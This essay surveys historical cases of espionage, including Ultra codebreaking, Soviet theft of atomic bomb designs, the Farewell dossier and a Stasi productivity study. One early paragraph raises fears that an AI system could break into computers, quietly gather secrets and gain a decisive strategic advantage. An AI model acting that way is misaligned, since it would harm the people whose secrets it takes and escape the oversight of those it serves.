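# Historical cases where espionage shifted the strategic balance between states

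## What it means for stolen information to shift the balance between states

Espionage means obtaining information that another state is trying to keep secret. Governments do it by recruiting people who know the secrets, breaking the codes that protect messages and, in recent decades, hacking computers. States have used these methods to copy each other's weapons, read an enemy's orders within hours of transmission, and place spies inside the agencies meant to catch them. Historians and former intelligence officers disagree about how much difference espionage has made. The main questions are when secret information has changed which state prevailed and how anyone could know.

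Some writers use "espionage" more narrowly. Keegan (2012), in *Inteligencia militar*, the Spanish edition of *Intelligence in War* (2003), reserves the word for human sources and treats codebreaking separately. The wider sense suits the question better, because an enemy's plan is equally useful to a government whether a clerk copied it or a mathematician deciphered it.

The strategic balance between rival states is their relative ability to win a war, deter one or impose terms. In *Intelligence in War*, a review of Keegan's book for a CIA journal, Warner criticizes Keegan for writing about generals and admirals but leaving out the level at which national leaders set policy for a whole government. This omission matters because a state can gain on a rival without fighting, for example by building a weapon sooner or learning how much the other side will concede in a negotiation.

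People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, because a system that could break into computers and read everything on them might collect far more secrets than any human intelligence service has. They fear it could quietly build up what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination.

Claims about the value of a theft or a broken code are easier to compare with three grades:

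- Information is **decisive** if, without it, a different side would probably have won, or a materially different settlement would have followed.
- It is **accelerating** if it changed the date or the cost of an outcome but probably not the outcome.
- It is **marginal** if it changed neither the outcome nor, by much, its date or cost.

Suppose a country at war steals the drawings of a rival's jet engine. The drawings are decisive if its own engineers could not have designed such an engine and it would have lost the war without one. They are accelerating if the engineers would have succeeded eighteen months later and the country would have won anyway, with heavier losses. They are marginal if the country already had a working engine on the test stand. These grades depend on the outcome being judged. One deciphered message can decide a battle but be marginal to the war, and a gain of eighteen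 months is decisive if the country would otherwise have lost the war within the year. For the strategic balance, the relevant outcome is that of the contest between the states.

### Agents, codes and ciphers

In British usage, an agent is someone who secretly passes information to an intelligence officer, who is a trained employee of the service. *How Spies Operate*, a guide by Britain's domestic security service, MI5, notes that Americans use the word differently, since an FBI agent is a member of the FBI's staff. A mole is an officer of one intelligence service who secretly works for a rival. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* restricts the term to someone sent to get a job inside the target service, but an officer who changes sides after ten years in the service can do just as much damage.

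Many secrets are sent as messages that others can intercept, which means picking them up and copying them, most often by listening to radio. Anyone with a suitable receiver can do this, so governments disguise their messages with a code or a cipher. The American codebreaker William Friedman explained the difference in lectures he wrote for new recruits around 1960, reprinted in *The Friedman Legacy* (Friedman, 2006). A code replaces whole words, phrases or sentences with groups of letters or numbers from a codebook, so that 4719 might stand for "the fleet will sail". A cipher replaces individual letters with others or changes their order. Clerks often do both, encoding a message first and then enciphering the code groups.

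The key is the part of the method that sender and receiver agree on and keep secret. The ancient cipher attributed to Julius Caesar, as the NSA's *Basic Cryptologic Glossary* (1955) describes it, replaces each letter with the one three places further along the alphabet, so ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. The general method is to shift along the alphabet, and the key is the number three. According to notes from Northern Kentucky University, an army that suspects the enemy has broken its cipher can keep the method and change the key, while replacing a code means compiling a book the size of a dictionary and getting new copies to everyone. Friedman adds that codebreakers can in theory solve every system except one, given enough time, labour, skill and intercepted messages. In practice, a solution may come too late to be of much use in a battle.

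Eavesdroppers may learn a lot from messages they cannot read by studying which stations call each other, from where, how often and at what length. This is called traffic analysis. *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, a history from the US National Security Agency, describes how the French used it in the First World War. They noticed that German cavalry divisions under the same corps used call signs (the letters by which a station identifies itself) with the same first letter. From this and the strength of the signals, they located four German combat groups at the outbreak of war, in Belgium, Luxembourg, the Woëvre and Lorraine. In 1918 the number of messages in one German cipher rose noticeably several days before an offensive, so the Allies could sometimes anticipate an attack even on days when they had not solved the cipher. The intelligence produced by interception,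 codebreaking and traffic analysis is called signals intelligence.

An officer can hack into computers without an agent and, as MI5 points out, without leaving the desk. The amount of data stolen could be immense.

### From a secret to an advantage

Keegan describes five stages that intelligence must pass through before it is useful to a commander. The first is acquisition, by agents, interception or cameras. Not everything worth knowing is secret, and Keegan recalls a former CIA director who told analysts to stop hunting for things they could look up in a newspaper or an academic monograph. Countries differ in what they keep secret, and Stalin's government restricted even telephone directories and street maps.

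The next stage is delivery, which means getting the information to someone who can use it while it is still true. Keegan thinks this is usually the hardest stage, especially for human agents, because the enemy may be watching them and may arrest them at the meeting place. Codebreakers can have an advantage here, because enemy messages that they break quickly give them news almost as events happen, but only if somebody has set up a system for passing the results on. Hinsley (1992), a Cambridge historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, gives an example in his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. He recalls that the British deciphered a large volume of German messages during the Norwegian campaign of 1940 but could make no practical use of them, because they lacked expertise and secure procedures for communicating them.

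In the third stage, acceptance, somebody has to believe the report. A volunteer may be working for the other side, and the enemy may have caught a genuine agent and taken control of him. Intercepted messages look more trustworthy, but they can be false, and a true one may hold only part of the truth. Keegan cites the American statesman Henry Stimson on the difference between reading a man's letters and reading his mind. Bad news is especially hard to get accepted. *Intelligence in War* (Suter, 2021), an Australian commentator's summary of Keegan, gives the example of Vietnam, where CIA officers in the field kept warning that the United States could not win, but people up the chain of command doctored their reports, so the White House received a far more optimistic account.

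The next stage is interpretation. Most intelligence arrives in scraps, specialists disagree about which scraps matter, and a superior may have to guess. The last stage is implementation. Intelligence officers have to persuade the people who command armies, and Keegan doubts that any report is ever pure enough to leave a commander certain.

A sixth requirement is the means to act. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Spy and the State* argues that intelligence is worth having only if the state can use it. Greece in 1941 is an example. From January the British could follow the German build-up through Ultra, the Allied name for intelligence from decrypted high-grade enemy ciphers. Hinsley thinks Ultra might have shown them that no force they could spare from the Middle East would stop the attack. They sent troops anyway. Once the Germans were advancing, Ultra could at best help the British retreat in good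 order. To use a stolen blueprint, a state needs engineers and factories rather than divisions.

In this invented case, only delivery fails. A clerk in a naval dockyard learns that a squadron will sail on Thursday to attack an undefended port, and gives a courier a note saying so. The admiral who should receive the note trusts the clerk, and the staff would understand it at once. The admiral would then order an ambush, using fuelled submarines that are a few hours from the route. But snow blocks the railway, and the courier arrives on Saturday, after the squadron has left the port in ruins.

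If each of the six steps in the chain succeeds four times in five, and the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds only about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). This figure is only an illustration because real steps are not independent. Commanders, for example, more readily believe a source that has been right before. Still, it suggests how an intelligence service could be good at every part of its job and seldom change anything, which is roughly what Keegan concluded about intelligence in war.

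Real failures are harder to assign to one stage. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete had full details of the German airborne attack in good time. Suter counts 42,460 British Commonwealth and Greek soldiers against 22,040 Germans, yet the Germans took the island. Suter blames the Allied commander, General Bernard Freyberg, for spreading the defenders out to meet a landing from the sea that never came. Suter writes that Freyberg did not accept the intelligence, but offers the case as an illustration of interpretation and implementation. Freyberg may have believed the intelligence about the parachutists but misjudged what would follow them, which would be a failure of interpretation. Hinsley still credits the warning with making the German victory Pyrrhic, and according to Suter, Hitler decided never again to use the parachute division in that kind of attack.

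### What would have happened otherwise

Judging how much a piece of information mattered requires a reasoned account of what would have happened without it, which historians call a counterfactual. Hinsley's lecture is a good guide to the method because he had mixed feelings about it.

Hinsley separates the question of how a source directly influenced operations from the question of how that influence changed the course of the war. Historians can study the first through documents that show what the decrypts contained, when they reached each commander, what else the commander knew, and what orders followed. On this evidence, Hinsley argues that Ultra alone made it possible to control the German U-boats in the last four months of 1941. The files can't answer the second question, because they all describe a war in which that success had already happened. Secrecy made the question harder still.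 Until the 1970s, people writing histories and memoirs either did not know about Ultra or could not mention it, so they recorded its effects without the cause.

The historian therefore has to work out how the war would have gone without Ultra. Hinsley calls this "a difficult exercise, not to say a dubious one", and compares it to attempts to write the history of the United States without railways. He does it anyway because he thinks nobody can grasp Ultra's significance otherwise, and he tries to depart as little as possible from what the records establish. Britain survived until June 1941 with little benefit from Ultra. The Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none, so far as Hinsley knew, and the United States entered the war that December. Hinsley concludes that the Allies would have won without Ultra, so it was not decisive. But he rejects the word "marginal" just as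 firmly, because the war lasted another three and a half years, long enough for intelligence to matter. He argues that Ultra brought victory sooner, and that without it the Normandy landings might have slipped from 1944 to 1946.

A counterfactual of this kind avoids a problem in Keegan's approach because it does not require ranking causes by importance. A reviewer for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, objected that if one breaks a battle into enough separate causes, none of them will ever look like the most important, so Keegan's conclusion is almost a tautology. Suppose an army holds a mountain pass because it had both a warning and a fresh division to send, and would have lost the pass if either had been missing. Both were decisive for that battle, and there is no need to decide which mattered more.

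It is easy to misjudge the effect of intelligence by imagining its absence and assuming that everything else would have stayed the same, when opponents would also have acted differently. In the second half of 1941 the British used decrypts to sink the supply ships of Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa. The Germans responded by sending aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean, which neutralised the British base at Malta and, Hinsley says, cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts. But 21 of those U-boats came from the Atlantic, so the decrypts also relieved the convoys there. An account of the war without the decrypts therefore has to return those U-boats to the Atlantic. It also has to consider whether the British could have got the information they needed from other sources. At the battle of Mareth in Tunisia in 1943, Ultra gave full details of the enemy's strength,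 but the British were already learning enough from field intelligence and air reconnaissance.

The further an account moves from what happened, the more guesses it requires. Hinsley is willing to argue about a delayed invasion, but he will not say whether the Soviet Union would meanwhile have beaten Germany, or what the Allies would have decided about the atom bomb.

Insiders have been less cautious. Friedman quotes General Chamberlin, operations officer to the American commander Douglas MacArthur, who wrote that intelligence had shortened the Pacific war by at least two years. Friedman uses a two-year saving to calculate that a dollar spent on communications intelligence was worth a thousand spent on other military activities. The ratio depends on the two-year estimate, for which Friedman offers little evidence beyond the word of people who had used the intelligence.

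Even direct influence can be hard to establish. In December 1944 a German offensive in the Ardennes took the Allies by surprise. *Records and Memory* (siginthistorian, 2025), a blog post by a former historian of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, compares four accounts of the intelligence beforehand, all by people who had been at Bletchley. Traffic analysts writing in 1945 said that the low level of German radio activity had to some extent suggested that the enemy was hiding something. Some forty years later one of them, Neil Webster, remembered much more: a message putting all the armoured divisions on a new radio network, and a decision at a meeting not to report what this looked like, partly for fear of seeming silly. Ralph Bennett, who had drafted reports from the decrypts, believed that field commanders had more than once misread what Bletchley sent them, but he worked only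 from the signals released by the 1970s. Hinsley, who had a wider range of records, also thought the Allies should have done better, though he put it less strongly. If Webster's memory is right, the failure came before the information reached any commander, whereas Bennett's account places it afterwards.

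## Soviet atomic espionage and the date of the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan. The bomb was a copy of an American design that Soviet spies had supplied. Since the end of the Cold War, historians have been able to use Russian documents and memoirs to compare what the spies delivered with what the Soviet project lacked.

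An atomic bomb of that period needed roughly 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 5 kilograms of plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, and raising that share, which is called enrichment, takes an enormous plant. Engineers make plutonium by leaving uranium in a nuclear reactor and then extracting the plutonium chemically. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort that included British and Canadian scientists, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington State. Its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives surrounding the metal went off simultaneously and squeezed it until a chain reaction ran through it.

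### What each spy could take

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had settled in England, joined British nuclear weapons research in 1941 and offered his help to the Soviet embassy in London. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a history based on Russian publications, he always refused payment. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through very fine filters, and that August he moved to Los Alamos. He gave the Soviets data on the diffusion process, an explanation of implosion, and a sketch of the bomb showing its components and main dimensions. In September 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, he also told his courier, Harry Gold, how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium.

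Theodore Hall, a much more junior physicist at Los Alamos, worked on implosion experiments and told the Soviets about the method. Prosecutors never charged him. The evidence against him is mainly decrypted Soviet cables, released in 1995, and a cryptic admission he made two years later.

David Greenglass was an army machinist who made moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by congressional staff, relies on his court testimony. He said he had handed over sketches of the moulds, a list of people who might agree to spy, and a diagram of the bomb with a written explanation.

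Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. The *New York Times* then suggested that he had played a crucial role in the Soviet copy of the bomb. Carr, a historian at the laboratory, disagrees in *Oscar Seborer* (2020). Seborer was a technician in the group that built the circuit for firing all the detonators together, so he probably knew that circuit well and little else. Nobody knows what he passed on. Carr judges that what he could have taken was about as valuable as Greenglass's material and far less valuable than that of Fuchs, who attended meetings across the laboratory and knew something of every division's work.

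Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Montreal, gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought his written report on atomic energy was more useful than the samples, because he had visited the Chicago reactor laboratory three times and understood some of the problems of building the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

### From Los Alamos to Kurchatov

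Moscow first heard of a British bomb project in September 1941 from an agent in London, whom Shamberg identifies as the diplomat Donald Maclean. Georgi Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, became suspicious without help from spies when he noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped printing articles on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. Stalin suspected that the early intelligence reports were a trick to make him waste resources during the war. He approved a small project only in February 1943, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

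Almost all the stolen material went to Kurchatov. In a July 1943 memorandum he counted 237 reports from the United States, including 29 on gaseous diffusion, 29 on uranium-graphite reactors, and 55 on the chemistry of uranium. He wrote to the minister supervising the project that espionage had allowed him to skip many laborious stages of research. But he could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on a book by the historian David Holloway, he proposed promising lines of research and presented ideas in meetings and seminars as his own. His colleagues then did the research independently, which took time but also tested the stolen claims.

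The political leaders made much less use of the material. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who received the reports, suspected disinformation. Kurchatov's laboratory had only 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. Fuchs warned that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July 1945, but Stalin started a full-scale effort only after Hiroshima. In the chain described earlier, this was a failure of acceptance that lasted about two years.

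According to Atomic Archive, Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, and his colleagues needed many experiments and calculations to establish that it was genuine, and then decided to copy it. Khariton later explained that the first test had to succeed given the tension with the United States, so any other choice would have been irresponsible. He also had personal reasons to be careful. Veterans of the project recalled that Beria kept a list of who would be shot and who imprisoned if the test failed. On the day of the test, Beria telephoned a physicist who had watched an American explosion at Bikini Atoll and asked whether this one looked the same. Most of the people who designed the parts learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American model.

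### Estimates of the time saved

In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme "by 18 months" at least. Its staff reasoned that the Americans had built three kinds of enrichment plant because they did not know which would work best, whereas the Soviets could go straight to the best one. They also thought that if the United States had known early in the war everything the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further on by 1951. This is a sensible way to estimate the time lost to wrong turns, but it measures the time saved in a project with plenty of uranium, and the Soviet project had very little.

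Historians with access to Russian sources differ on how much time espionage saved. The Carnegie Quarterly article estimates that without it, the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. Shamberg cites several publications that estimate the American design saved one year. In 1946, the American physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that a capable country would need about five years to build a bomb, which also pointed to 1951. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a history of such forecasts, Gordin notes that none of them explicitly allowed for spying.

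The Soviets' own design also provides some evidence. They began experiments on it in the spring of 1948 and tested it successfully in 1951. It weighed about half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. Khariton and his co-author Yurii Smirnov said that copying the American bomb had slowed this work, so without the copy the Soviet design might have been ready before 1951. But its designers had spent years studying a bomb that worked, and nobody can say how they would have fared without doing so.

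The error in the CIA's forecast doesn't measure what the spies contributed, though it is sometimes used to suggest a larger effect. From July 1948 the agency's analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of a first Soviet bomb, and they repeated this five days before the test, nearly four years too late. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) attributes the error to their use of the American project as a timetable and their reliance on pre-war geological surveys, which made Soviet uranium look scarcer than it was. The analysts also made too little allowance for captured German scientists, published information and the fact that a bomb was now known to work. They had a good clue that their date was wrong from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, who reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to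 make uranium metal, when total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year.

In Russia the argument has been about credit more than dates. After the Soviet collapse, the former intelligence officers Pavel Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov claimed that the bomb was mainly the work of the intelligence services. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected this, pointing to the strength of Soviet nuclear physics before the war. Khariton and a colleague had published calculations on chain reactions in 1939 and 1940, and Flerov had helped to discover that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. The paper also argued that stolen documents were useless without people and factories able to act on them. But Khariton called the first bomb a replica of the American one, an admission that is more credible because it reduced the physicists' share of the credit. On the evidence, the spies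 supplied a design and the physicists turned it into a bomb, but this does not show how long the physicists would have needed alone. National pride is still involved. *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project* (Chernyshev, 2025), a review from the Russian weapons centre at Sarov, describes the country's achievements in those years as made "without any assistance".

### Why a stolen design may save little time

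A country cannot test a bomb until it has both a design and the fissile material. Suppose, for illustration, that making enough plutonium takes 46 months and finishing the design with stolen drawings takes 40. The country tests in month 46, six months after the design is finished. Plutonium production is then on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets a project's finishing date, so saving time on any other task does not bring the test forward. The table shows what happens if the country has no drawings and the design takes longer.

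| Extra design time without the drawings | Design ready | Plutonium ready | Test | Delay to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 46 | Month 46 | Month 46 | None |
| 12 months | Month 52 | Month 46 | Month 52 | 6 months |
| 24 months | Month 64 | Month 46 | Month 64 | 18 months |

In this example, the first six months of design work that the spies save make no difference to the date of the test.

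Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, told the Soviet leadership that a bomb within about five years was realistic if he could get uranium. According to Gordin, an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply. Soviet miners in Central Asia were sending ore down mountain paths on donkeys, while Kurchatov's experimental reactor needed about 50 tons of pure uranium metal. He got it largely because Soviet teams in occupied Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium compounds. The reactor first ran on 25 December 1946.

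The first production reactor reached full power in June 1948 but broke down several times, and engineers shut it for major repairs from January to the end of March 1949. A separate plant delivered its first plutonium in February, and workers finished the bomb's two plutonium hemispheres only at the beginning of August. According to Shamberg, the designers had solved all their problems by January. If the design was ready seven months before the hemispheres, saving a year on design brought the test forward by only about five months.

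That figure may be too low, because the designers also carried out a long programme of tests between January and August. If they needed all that time, the design was not ready early, and the full year counts. So if copying the bomb saved a year of design work, a reasonable estimate is that it brought the Soviet bomb forward by five months to a year.

Stolen information could also speed up production. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the Soviets had a wide gap in their knowledge of reactors unless they had an informant in that field. It suspected Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada and fled to the Soviet bloc in 1950. Kurchatov's memorandum shows that by July 1943 he had 29 reports on uranium-graphite reactors, the type that later made his plutonium. Many of the reports on uranium chemistry must also have been useful, since they contained data on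 making the pure metal. Production was the slower task, so every month saved there could bring the test forward, but nobody has worked out how many months the reports saved.

Fuchs's data on gaseous diffusion did less to hasten the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium. Shamberg also gives the Smyth Report, a published official history of the American project, much of the credit for the Soviet choice of gaseous diffusion. Even knowing which process to use, Soviet engineers still had most of the work to do. The filters needed about a million pores per square centimetre, machines kept breaking down, and the plant at first enriched uranium to only 75 per cent when the bomb-makers needed 94. German specialists brought in to advise said they had only dreamed of a plant on that scale, and could not help.

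Espionage could plausibly have brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to three years. A gain of one year requires only that the stolen design saved most of a year and the reactor reports saved a few more months. Three years would require a large saving in production, for which there is less evidence.

### A stolen design that failed

Fuchs also told the Soviets about American work on the hydrogen bomb, which releases energy by fusing light nuclei. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to use an atomic bomb to heat part of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, so that fusion would start there and spread through the rest. Fuchs attended a secret conference on this idea at Los Alamos in April 1946.

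The design did not work. In 1950, calculations at Los Alamos showed that lighting the deuterium would take huge quantities of tritium, an even heavier and very expensive form of hydrogen. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead. Even if the deuterium lit, heat would escape faster than the reaction could replace it. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) drew on a secret 1952 history in which Bethe said that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong. Bethe added that if the Soviets had started from what Fuchs told them, they must have failed in the same way.

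Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes the findings of German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist who had worked from closed archives. Intelligence from the United States first aroused Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb, and Soviet physicists kept trying to make Teller's design, which they called the "tube", work until early 1954. In a second project, they built a bomb that Andrei Sakharov had proposed, made of alternating layers of light and heavy elements, and tested it successfully in August 1953. *The Secret of the Soviet Hydrogen Bomb*, an article in *Physics Today*, argues that work on this bomb may also have led the Soviets to their later and far more powerful designs.

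Fuchs had passed on the idea of radiation implosion, which uses the radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a second charge. It became central to the American design that succeeded, but neither side understood its importance until years later. Hirsch and Mathews suggested that Soviet scientists could instead have worked out the idea from the fallout of the American design's first test in 1952. Holloway reports later evidence from Goncharov that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from that test.

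Fuchs was equally honest about the plutonium bomb and the hydrogen bomb, but he could give the Soviets a working design only for the plutonium bomb, which the Americans had exploded in the desert. Teller's hydrogen bomb existed only in calculations, and the Americans had not yet found a way to make it work.

### What the earlier date changed

The test did not give the Soviet Union a usable arsenal. The Soviet Union built its first production bombs in 1950, but stored them in pieces at the design centre and did not deliver them to the armed forces. The United States had about 50 bombs in 1948 and about 250 a year later. By 1953 it had 1,169, and the Soviet Union had about 100. Holloway concludes that Stalin did not feel secure after the test, and the Carnegie Quarterly article adds that the test alarmed the United States before the Soviet Union had a significant atomic force.

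Fuchs's production figures may have been more useful to Stalin in the first years after the war. They helped him know how few bombs the Americans had. There were nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, far too few to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union. Stalin took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe while the American monopoly lasted. He might well have done so without the figures, because he had decided that the best response to the bomb was to show no fear of it.

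The early test had a large effect on American policy. In late 1949 the scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission unanimously opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb sooner than expected and might be ahead on this weapon too. President Truman ordered the work to continue on 31 January 1950. Fuchs had signed his confession four days earlier, which Holloway considers too late to have affected the decision. But Hirsch and Mathews think the case influenced a second order six weeks later, for an all-out programme. So the spying may have undone part of the Soviet Union's gain, first by producing an early surprise and then by coming to light. A first test in 1953 would have matched the CIA's forecast and caused less alarm.

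In a foreword to Shamberg's study, the economist Raymond Franck also links the test to NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that extended containment of communism worldwide. He lists the communist victory in China and the invasion of South Korea as other causes, although NSC-68 was finished two months before the invasion.

Historians disagree about whether the bomb encouraged Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of South Korea. He refused North Korea's request in 1949 and agreed early in 1950, so the timing fits. But the communists also won in China in 1949, and American troops had left South Korea by the middle of that year. Stalin could have changed his mind for either reason. He had almost no atomic weapons to fight with, which suggests that the bomb could have given him confidence at most.

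The theft of the atomic bomb design sped up the Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had the physicists, industry and determination to build one without it, and would probably have done so by 1952. The stolen hydrogen bomb material made little difference, because it led to a dead end and the Soviets succeeded by another route. To call the atomic theft decisive, one would have to show that the United States would have used a longer monopoly to impose a different settlement. It had no clear strategy for doing so during its four-year monopoly, but for most of that time it had only a handful of bombs, and by 1951 or 1952 it would have had hundreds.

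## Theft of industrial and military technology in the Cold War

By the early 1980s, Soviet collectors were sending home about 100,000 Western documents and several thousand pieces of equipment a year, covering technologies from radar to fibreglass. Few of these mattered much alone, as the design of the atomic bomb had, so their effect on the balance between East and West depended on their combined value. This effect is easiest to measure in East Germany, because a database of the technical material its foreign spies delivered survived the collapse of the state.

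### How Soviet industry ordered what it wanted

A Soviet weapons designer who wanted a Western document or machine sent a request to the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, which included the ministers of the main defence industries and coordinated all of the country's weapons development. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's public report *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the VPK combined requests from twelve industries into one list, ranked them and set aside about half a billion roubles a year for them. It then assigned each request to one or more collectors, mainly the KGB, the chief Soviet intelligence service, and the GRU, the military intelligence service. The foreign trade ministry and scientific bodies whose members travelled abroad also collected, and East European services took on requests,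 often in return for economic concessions.

In the early 1980s, the Soviet electronics ministry asked intelligence collectors to obtain an American machine for testing memory chips. They got one, and engineers copied its design, saving several hundred man-years of work.

A state committee for science and technology processed the stolen material and checked that industry was using it. Each ministry reported how much money the material had saved, and the VPK compiled the results every year for the political leadership. Kurchatov had to present stolen ideas as his own, but the people running these factories had asked for the material and were ready to believe it.

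In a typical year the collectors fully or partly satisfied about a third of the requests. Engineers used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents. About 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, many of them from NASA, so much of this collection was not espionage. But secret material mattered more than its volume suggests. Of the items that the Soviets judged most significant to their military research, about three-quarters were probably classified or under some other Western control, and the intelligence services helped obtain about 90 per cent.

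A second programme used front companies and false export papers to buy machinery in bulk for production lines. Over about ten years it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment.

### The Farewell documents

Western governments learned how large the effort was from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated material for Directorate T, the KGB's technology section. He volunteered to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, and gave it 4,000 documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. In *Duping the Soviets*, Weiss (1996) describes reading the documents while on Reagan's National Security Council staff. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's operating arm, and listed what the Soviets still wanted.

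Weiss writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, about twice the share that the Office of the Secretary of Defense gave for the whole VPK programme. The Office's figure covers a single year, however, and collectors kept trying to fill the remaining orders.

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the head of the CIA, that the United States use the KGB's shopping list to supply Line X with versions of what it wanted that would look genuine but later fail. According to Weiss, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss thought the scheme would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the KGB would then distrust everything it had stolen.

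The best-known story about this operation is disputed. The columnist William Safire, who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, wrote in the Taipei Times (2004) that CIA computer sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia, supposedly on a gas pipeline in 1982. Weiss's 1996 account said only that "flawed turbines" were installed on a gas pipeline and did not mention an explosion. This omission is weak evidence against the explosion, since parts of the operation may still have been secret. But a faulty turbine can stop a pipeline without blowing it up, and Safire's column, published 22 years after the supposed explosion, is weak evidence that it happened.

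The Soviets arrested Vetrov over a stabbing, discovered his spying during the investigation and executed him in 1983. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss believes that Soviet technology collection never recovered, which seems too strong because some GRU officers escaped exposure, and in 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense still described a large programme whose list of requests was growing by about 15 per cent a year.

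### What the Soviets saved

In one of the most successful thefts, the Soviets obtained documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. They estimated that the documents saved their aviation and radar industries five years of development and more than a thousand man-years of research, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense valued at $55 million.

The ministries reported that the whole VPK programme saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980, or about $2.2 billion at the rate the American analysts used for research. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, a 1980s article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites estimates given to Congress of far more than $100 billion, at least 45 times as much. The rouble figure covers only five years and omits capital costs, but those omissions seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. The American analysts warned that Soviet managers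 tended to exaggerate savings to make themselves look important, but they thought the ministries' estimates were conservative on the whole.

Stolen material shortened Soviet research projects by up to two years if they were well advanced, and by up to five if they were at an early stage. But the time needed to bring a new weapon into service stayed about the same. The Soviets used the stolen material to make their weapons more sophisticated, and moved some of the resources it freed to other projects.

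Soviet factories outside the favoured industries often struggled to use foreign technology at all. Economists use the term "absorptive capacity" for the skill, industry and organisation needed to turn acquired knowledge into working products. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes*, a study of Soviet imports, found that defence and energy projects put new equipment to use promptly, while most other sectors took much longer. One reason was that officials discouraged factory managers from talking to foreign suppliers, so workers often installed the machines wrongly. Factories with stolen machines also lacked this help, since they had no supplier to consult.

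### Measuring the effect in East Germany

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, ran both foreign intelligence and the secret police. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the economists Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the Stasi's database of 189,725 scientific and technical items from informants in the West. All but about 1,500 of the items arrived between 1970 and 1989. Stasi evaluators had recorded each item's date, source and keywords, and the economists used the keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors. Electronics and computing accounted for about two-thirds of the items they could assign to a sector.

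They then compared the flow of information with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. They calculated it from confidential East German records, because the government had an interest in flattering the published figures. Their main equation, slightly simplified, is:

Δgⱼₜ = ρsⱼₜ + ηpⱼₜ − θgⱼₜ + λⱼ + πₜ + εⱼₜ

In this equation, g is the logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP in sector j at time t, and Δg is the change in that gap over the next three years. The number of stolen items received over the previous three years, per million euros of East German output, is s. The difference in patent applications between the two countries, also relative to output, is p, which stands in for their own research. The equation also accounts for the initial gap, lasting differences between sectors (λ) and events that affected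 all sectors in the same period (π), while ε is what remains unexplained. If espionage helped East Germany catch up, ρ should be negative.

Glitz and Meyersson estimated ρ at −0.049. The flow of information had a standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread, of 1.4 items per million euros. The gap therefore narrowed by about 6.9 percentage points over three years, measured in logarithms, in a sector that received one standard deviation more information (0.049 × 1.4 ≈ 0.069). Leaving out electronics changed the estimate only to −0.043. With yearly changes it shrank to −0.031, and by their more cautious statistical test this result could have been due to chance. They expected a smaller effect over one year because factories needed time to use what they received.

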